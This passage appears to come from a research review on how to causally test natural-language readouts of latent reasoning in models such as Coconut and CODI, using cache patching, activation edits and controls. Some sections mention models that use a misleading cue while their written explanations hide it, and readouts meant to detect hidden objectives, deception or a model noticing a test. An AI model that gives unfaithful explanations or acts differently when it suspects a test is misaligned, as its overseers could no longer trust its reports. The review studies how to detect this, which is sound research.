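CODI hardly ever followed the edits, even early in training. Coconut followed them much more often at first, but did so less as its accuracy improved. Between epochs 11 and 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while its responsiveness to the edits fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. The largest drop came between epochs 15 and 16, when training replaced the third written step with a thought. When Jin and colleagues delayed that replacement by six epochs in another run, the drop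 also came six epochs later.

The thoughts never mattered much on these puzzles. When the researchers replaced all of them with random noise, 13.9% of answers changed at epoch 6, 6.5% at epoch 15, 6.2% at epoch 16 and none at epoch 48. Between epochs 15 and 16, the model's responsiveness to edits collapsed, but its sensitivity to noise barely changed. The model had probably relied on the remaining written steps, and no thought replaced them when training deleted them. That explanation is more likely than the thoughts ceasing to matter at epoch 16, though a finer measure complicates it a little. In the puzzles where the model stopped following the edit, noise weakened its preferred answer less at epoch 16 than at epoch 15 on the edited version, but more on the original. Swapping thoughts between original and edited puzzles changed only 2 of 2,430 answers.

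To test whether the answer format matters, Jin and colleagues trained Coconut on two versions of the same GSM8K problems, one asking for a number and the other asking the model to choose between two numbers by letter. During training, the share of answers that changed under noise rose from 64.1% to 87.4% with open answers but fell from 31.6% to 10.1% with two choices. Guessing limits how often a two-choice answer can change, so the levels aren't comparable, but the opposite trends are striking. Coconut also beat written reasoning on the two-choice version, where its thoughts mattered less, and lost to it on the open one. The evidence about format is only suggestive, because the two models were trained separately and the wrong options could have contained clues.

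Training the thoughts to be more readable made the model a little more responsive to edits. In one run, the researchers trained each thought to decode, through the model's own output matrix, to the first token of the category that the deleted step reached. At the end of training, responsiveness was 30%, versus 10% in a standard run on the same schedule. The model had learned to put the right category in its thoughts, in a form the logit lens could read, but it still failed to follow the edit 70% of the time.

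### Which part of memory carries the sum

Even when a thought affects the answer, it may do so through something other than the vector that a translator reads. At every layer and position, a language model saves two vectors, a key and a value, in a memory called the cache. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the keys to set how much each position's value contributes to a mixture, which the token receives. A thought can therefore influence the answer through the hidden state that the model feeds forward, the keys or the values.

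Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, tried to separate these routes. In their example, Alice has 7 red balls and 8 blue ones and gives away 2 red ones, so she has 13 balls left. Another version of the problem leaves her with 11 red balls. If the researchers copy the relevant part of the cache from the second run into the first, the model should answer 11 + 8 = 19.

In one CODI model based on GPT-2, the values carried nearly all of the effect. Copying only the values from two of the twelve layers, at the last latent step, made the new answer the most probable of a small fixed set in 87.5% to 90.8% of cases. Copying the values from the two layers above them did so in under 3%. Copying only the keys or only the current hidden state worked much less well. The effect was spread over several thoughts. Copying the values from a single position worked in 20.3% of cases, while copying them from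 three or more worked in at least 98.4%. The model also needed the values in the upper layers. When Ding and colleagues replaced these with values from a random problem, the model kept its original answer in only 21.1% of cases.

There was also no simple representation of 11 to copy. Transfer was much weaker when the source problem shared only the final answer, or only some of the quantities, than when it matched fully. A translator's sentence such as "it holds 11 red balls" would simplify something that depends on the rest of the problem.

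This needn't contradict the experiments that overwrote CODI's thoughts. When researchers replace the fifth thought before the model processes it, the model computes new keys and values from the replacement. Ding and colleagues copied the hidden state after the model had already stored the earlier thoughts' values in its cache. A translator that reads only this last hidden state might therefore find the right number in a copy that the answer doesn't depend on.

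The result depends on the model as well as the method. In Llama models with eight billion parameters, copying the thoughts' part of the cache never produced the new answer, while copying the question's part almost always did. Copying the question's part already worked before the first thought. On these short synthetic problems, the information that determined the answer was in the question's part of the cache, but the tests don't show that larger models never use their thoughts.

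Three new CODI models trained from GPT-2 were also accurate, but copying values from the same two layers worked only 4.9% to 13.8% of the time. In all three, neither the thoughts nor the question was enough alone, though copying the whole cache worked at least 86.5% of the time. The detailed mechanism is therefore specific to one trained model rather than to CODI in general.

### True of the vector, false of the reasoning

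A translator that reads the fifth thought of Liang and Pan's model might write, "The model has computed 29 and will multiply it by 6." The model did compute 29, and the vector contains it. But the claim about multiplication is false of this thought, because restoring the fifth thought has no effect on the answer. The 29 that the model multiplies by 6 comes from earlier positions.

The sentence would still pass the usual checks, including the gold trace and the shuffled-activation control, because the 29 comes from this activation.

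A more accurate translator wouldn't solve this, because whether a thought is used depends on what the rest of the model does with the vector afterwards, and the translator receives only the vector. It could learn during training that certain kinds of thought usually matter, but the new CODI models suggest that such patterns may not hold even across random seeds. Two models could produce the same 29 in the same thought, and one might multiply it by 6 while the other never uses it. If the vectors and the question were identical, a translator would have no basis for describing the two thoughts differently.

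## What a causal test of a readout must show

To find out whether a model uses what a readout describes, researchers have to predict how changing the vector will affect the translator's text and the model's answer, then make the change and check both against the prediction. Few experiments have measured both the text and the answer.

### Which tests each readout has faced

In the table, the text-only, shuffled-state and mismatched-knowledge columns cover tests of where a readout's words come from. The other columns show whether the readout or the model's behaviour changed as it should. A dash marks a test that doesn't apply or has no known result.

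| Readout | Text-only baseline | Shuffled state | Mismatched knowledge | Twin problem | State intervention | Edited readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | Failed | – | Mostly failed | – | – | – |
| LatentQA | No better than text | – | Failed | – | – | Behaviour followed, through edited weights |
| Activation oracles | Passed for hidden words, mostly failed elsewhere | – | Weak pass | Failed when a problem lacked information | Readout followed a shift in style | – |
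| Natural language autoencoders | Mixed | Passed | – | – | Readout followed steering | Rhyme followed about half the time |
| Oracles for Coconut and CODI thoughts | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| FLaRe's decoder | – | – | – | Mostly passed | Answer usually followed if both problems were solved | – |
| CALR's decoder | – | Passed | – | – | Answer followed, readout not checked | – |
| Logit lens on Coconut and CODI | – | Passed | – | Mostly passed on arithmetic | Mixed on arithmetic, failed on puzzles | – |
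| Jacobian lens on Ouro | – | – | – | – | Answer followed in 38% of trials | – |

For translators that write free-form sentences, researchers have mostly tested where the words come from. Most of the causal evidence about reasoning steps concerns readouts made of numbers or single words. *Activation Oracles* acknowledges part of this gap, noting that a question-and-answer interface gives up the ability to verify hypotheses through targeted interventions. But a researcher can still edit the activation, ask the oracle the same question again, and let the target model finish its answer.

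### What the prediction has to say

Šekrst and Geld take their standard from an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This was the change to expect if the original feature represented Texas, and a wrong description of the feature would probably have failed the test.

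A readout often combines words that identify the model's state with a claim that predicts what would happen if someone changed that state. In Šekrst and Geld's example, a readout mentions words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Only the claim about softening makes such a prediction. Šekrst and Geld propose editing that claim alone and passing the original and edited readouts through the reconstructor. If the two rebuilt vectors are the same, the reconstruction score never supported the claim. If they differ, researchers can add the difference to the model's state and watch its behaviour. Even then, the model may only be responding to the content of the edit, as it might have done when "rewarded" became "penalized".

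In the problem about Carmen's puzzles, the readout "this is a problem about minutes per puzzle" predicts very little. The readout "the model has 30 and will add 40" predicts that changing the 30 to 20 will change the answer from 70 to 60. Many of the vague oracle answers in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the first MATS team's report, couldn't be scored this way.

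The answer also has to change to the predicted value. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) builds its interventions around a known target answer and counts flips to that target, instead of measuring how much performance drops. If Carmen's total moves from 70 to 52, which isn't the predicted value, the edit disrupted the calculation but didn't show that the state held a 30.

Comparing only the final text can hide a real effect. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that a model which always picks the most probable token will write exactly the same text until an edit changes which token comes first. Suppose an edit lowers the translator's probability for "30" from 0.90 to 0.55 and raises it for "20" from 0.02 to 0.40. The readout still says 30, although the odds of 20 against 30 have risen about 33-fold. Ding and colleagues measure such shifts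 in the target model's answers with

Δ = [log p(new) − log p(old)] after the edit − [log p(new) − log p(old)] before it

The same formula works for a readout. Researchers should report both the shift in probability and the text, because the probability can shift without changing the text a reader sees.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose researchers change the 30 in Carmen's state to 20 and leave the question alone. The readout and the answer can each follow the edit or not:

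| | Answer becomes 60 | Answer stays at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Readout says 20 | The readout reports a value that seems to affect the answer | The state is readable, but the edited value does no visible work |
| Readout still says 30 | The state does some work that the translator misses | No evidence for either, and the edit may have failed |

When both follow, they support the claims that the value is present and that the model uses it, but not the rest of the sentence. A readout stating that the model got its 30 by subtracting 10 from 40 would pass the same test as one stating that it multiplied 10 by 3. To test where the 30 came from, researchers have to change the 10 or the 3 at an earlier stage and see whether the 30 changes.

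If editing a latent thought changes the readout but not the model's answer, the translator may be accurately decoding a leftover value that the model no longer uses, such as the 29 in the fifth thought of Liang and Pan's small model.

If editing the state changes the answer but not the translation, the translator is either reading the wrong part of the state or writing from its prior. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) gives an extreme example from a system that explains emotions by naming facial movements. The researchers trained a language model to name the active movements, then deleted from the state a movement that the prediction depended on. The text dropped that movement only 6% of the time, because the language model relied on which movements usually occur together. The researchers fixed this by tying each movement's chance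 of being named to its value in the state. This works when each movement has its own labelled value, but nobody has such labels for a continuous thought.

The same paper also checks that the text doesn't change when the researchers delete an irrelevant movement. A translator of reasoning needs this check too. If changing Carmen's sudoku time makes the readout of her crossword time change from 30 to 20, the translator isn't tracking the crossword time, even if the readout sometimes changes when the crossword time does.

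When neither effect follows the edit, the result shows very little. The edit may have been too weak or in the wrong layer, or the model may store the value elsewhere. In such cases, Eftekharizadeh allows only the conclusion "not established", and only for the site, strength and measurement that the researchers tried.

### An invented example with 200 trials

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers edit a state in 200 trials. The readout follows the edit in 150 of them (75%), and the answer follows in 120 (60%). Those totals are compatible with very different results:

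| Outcome | If both follow in 90 trials | If both follow in 120 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Readout and answer follow | 90 | 120 |
| Only the readout follows | 60 | 30 |
| Only the answer follows | 30 | 0 |
| Neither follows | 20 | 50 |

If the readout and the answer were independent, both would follow in 200 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 90 trials. The answer would then follow in 60% of the trials where the readout does (90 of 150) and 60% of those where it doesn't (30 of 50). These counts give no evidence that a changed readout helps predict a changed answer.

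If both follow in 120 trials, the answer follows in 80% of the trials where the readout does and in none of the others. Chance is a poor explanation for this. If the two were independent, the number of trials in which both follow would have a standard deviation of about 3 with these totals, and would usually fall between 84 and 96.

The edit could have changed the state every time and still produced the count of 90, if the translator and the model then made unrelated mistakes. A count of 120 wouldn't prove that the translator reads what the model uses. Perhaps 50 of the edits were too weak to change anything, so the readout and the answer failed together. Researchers can check for this by comparing trials with edits of similar size.

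Ouali and colleagues' swaps between twin problems allow the same calculation on real data. For FLaRe's first-stage model, the readout showed the twin's values in 81.0% of pairs, and the model gave the twin's answer in 44.1%. If the two were independent, both would happen in 35.7% of pairs. Both happened in 40.5%, and the maximum possible was 44.1%. For CODI, the figure would be 10.0% under independence. It was 16.1%, and the maximum possible was 24.8%. Both readouts seem to have some connection to the answer, but neither comes close to the perfect match in the invented example.

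### What to compare the edit with

The 150 changed readouts also need a baseline, because some would probably have changed after any edit of that size. Eftekharizadeh shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In the experiments, models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue made them pick that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned the expert. The experiments tested whether the model still used the cue internally while it wrote the explanation.

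In the strongest case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the model's state that predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95. In all three runs, intervening along it had a larger effect than intervening along a random direction with matching geometry. That would be a good result by the usual standards, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, with edits of comparable size. So only about 24% to 39% of the effect could depend on which option the cue named.

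A test of a readout can use the same control. Researchers could fit one direction to the intermediate results in Carmen-style problems and another to the same results shuffled among the problems. If editing along the shuffled direction changes "30" to "20" almost as often as editing along the first, the readout is responding mostly to the disturbance from the edit.

Researchers also need to measure the size of the edits they made. Two directions of the same length can still produce edits of different sizes, because the edit may also depend on how much of each direction the state already contains. In a fourth model, one measurement passed Eftekharizadeh's test, but the real and control edits differed in size. The paper reports both the pass and this problem, and does not change the criterion.

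### Edits outside the normal range

An edit can create a state that the model would never produce by itself. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* acknowledges that its own interventions can do this. The model's response to such a state may show little about its ordinary reasoning.

One remedy is to take the replacement state from a real run on a twin problem. The model then receives a vector that occurs in normal use, though combining it with the original question may still be unusual.

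Ding and colleagues copy values into the cache without the matching keys, which does not happen in an ordinary run. They treat a success as evidence that the values are sufficient under the recipient's keys, and compare the result with edits that copy both keys and values. To test whether the model needs a stored value, they replace it with one from a random problem of the same type, which is less unusual than setting it to zero. The test is conservative because two arithmetic problems of the same type share a lot of structure.

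Eftekharizadeh fixed the place and strength of the edit, and the decision rule, before looking at the test results, because raising the strength until the text changes would be searching for a positive result. A useful check on Fraser-Taliante and colleagues' rhyme edit would be how often a control edit of the same strength also changed the rhyme.

These precautions address much of the objection for twin problems, where natural replacements are easy to find. They help less with a readout such as "the model suspects a trick", because nobody can be sure which run would supply the same state without the suspicion.

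### Backup pathways

A model may keep the same result in several places, or have another way of reaching the answer. Changing one copy then has no effect even if the model normally uses it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep-learning theory, warns that a successful patch doesn't identify a unique cause and that a failed patch doesn't prove the variable irrelevant.

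Suppose Carmen's 30 is in both the second and third thoughts, and the model uses whichever copy still agrees with the question. Editing either thought leaves the answer at 70, but editing both changes it to 60. Researchers who tested one thought at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Six thoughts have only 63 combinations, so researchers could test them all, at least when they replace whole thoughts.

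Ding and colleagues' results show why this is needed, since the effect they measured was spread over several thoughts. The researchers also distinguish sufficiency from necessity, which a single test can confuse. A part of the cache is sufficient if copying it transfers the new answer, and necessary if corrupting it destroys the old one. For sufficiency, they require at least 80% success, with no more than 25% for the main competing part. For necessity, they require a drop of at least 50 percentage points. Only their main CODI model met both standards. A similar GPT-2 model passed the test for sufficiency but not the one for necessity.

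Backup pathways make a failed intervention hard to interpret, but a translator's claim still needs causal support. If a readout indicates that the model will use the value 30, and changing every known copy of that value doesn't change the answer, the claim has no causal support.

### Different directions in the same vector

Even when both follow, the translator and the target model may be responding to different parts of the vector. Let u be the direction that the translator reads and v the direction that the model uses. For a small edit δ, the two effects are roughly

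change in readout ≈ u · δ, and change in answer ≈ v · δ

If u and v are perpendicular, an edit along u changes only the readout and an edit along v changes only the answer. Replacing the whole thought changes both, so the readout would seem to pass the test perfectly even though the translator had read one copy of the 30 and the model had used another.

To separate them, researchers can estimate u from the gradient of the readout's log-probability and v from the gradient of the answer's, then edit along each direction in turn. If editing along u also changes the answer as predicted, the translator is reading something the model can use. These gradients describe only small changes, so researchers would still have to check that the effects hold for a full change from 30 to 20.

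This remedy makes the previous problem worse. A whole thought taken from a real run stays closer to the normal range but mixes all the directions together. Editing along one direction separates it from the others but may produce an unnatural vector. Agreement between the two methods would be much stronger evidence than either alone.

A spare copy can still be useful to an auditor if it always matches the one in use. But the two may differ on a new kind of problem, or after later training changes only one of them. Testing a translator only on cases where they match would not reveal this problem.

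### From arithmetic to open-ended reasoning

The prediction is easy to make in arithmetic because changing 30 to 20 implies an exact answer. A translator that passes the test on arithmetic may still fail on plans, motives or beliefs, and the target model may also handle other tasks differently.

Ding and colleagues found such differences even among fairly simple tasks. On arithmetic-like problems, copying the latent part of the cache transferred the answer in one-billion-parameter models, but in the eight-billion-parameter models the question's part carried the answer. The question's part also carried it in several non-arithmetic tasks, including some that the models could do only after extra training. The same translator, reading the same latent positions, could therefore describe a state that affects the answer in one case and a state with no visible effect on the answer in another.

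Ding and colleagues respond by testing each combination of model and task separately, and they draw no conclusion about the mechanism unless the model gets at least 80% of the unedited problems right. This works for short problems with known answers. Šekrst and Geld object that the independent check is missing for hidden objectives and deception, which are the cases translators are supposed to help with.

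That objection is right about ground truth, but a claim about a belief can still be tested by what it predicts. "The model thinks the user is a native Russian speaker" predicts which language the model will reply in. "The model thinks this is a test" is harder to test, because "the model finds this text artificial" predicts many of the same changes. Researchers would need cases where only one description fits, such as a clumsy, artificial-looking request that the model has good reason to believe is real. If removing "this is a test" from the state changes the model's behaviour there as much as it does on an obvious test, the readout has probably mislabelled the state.
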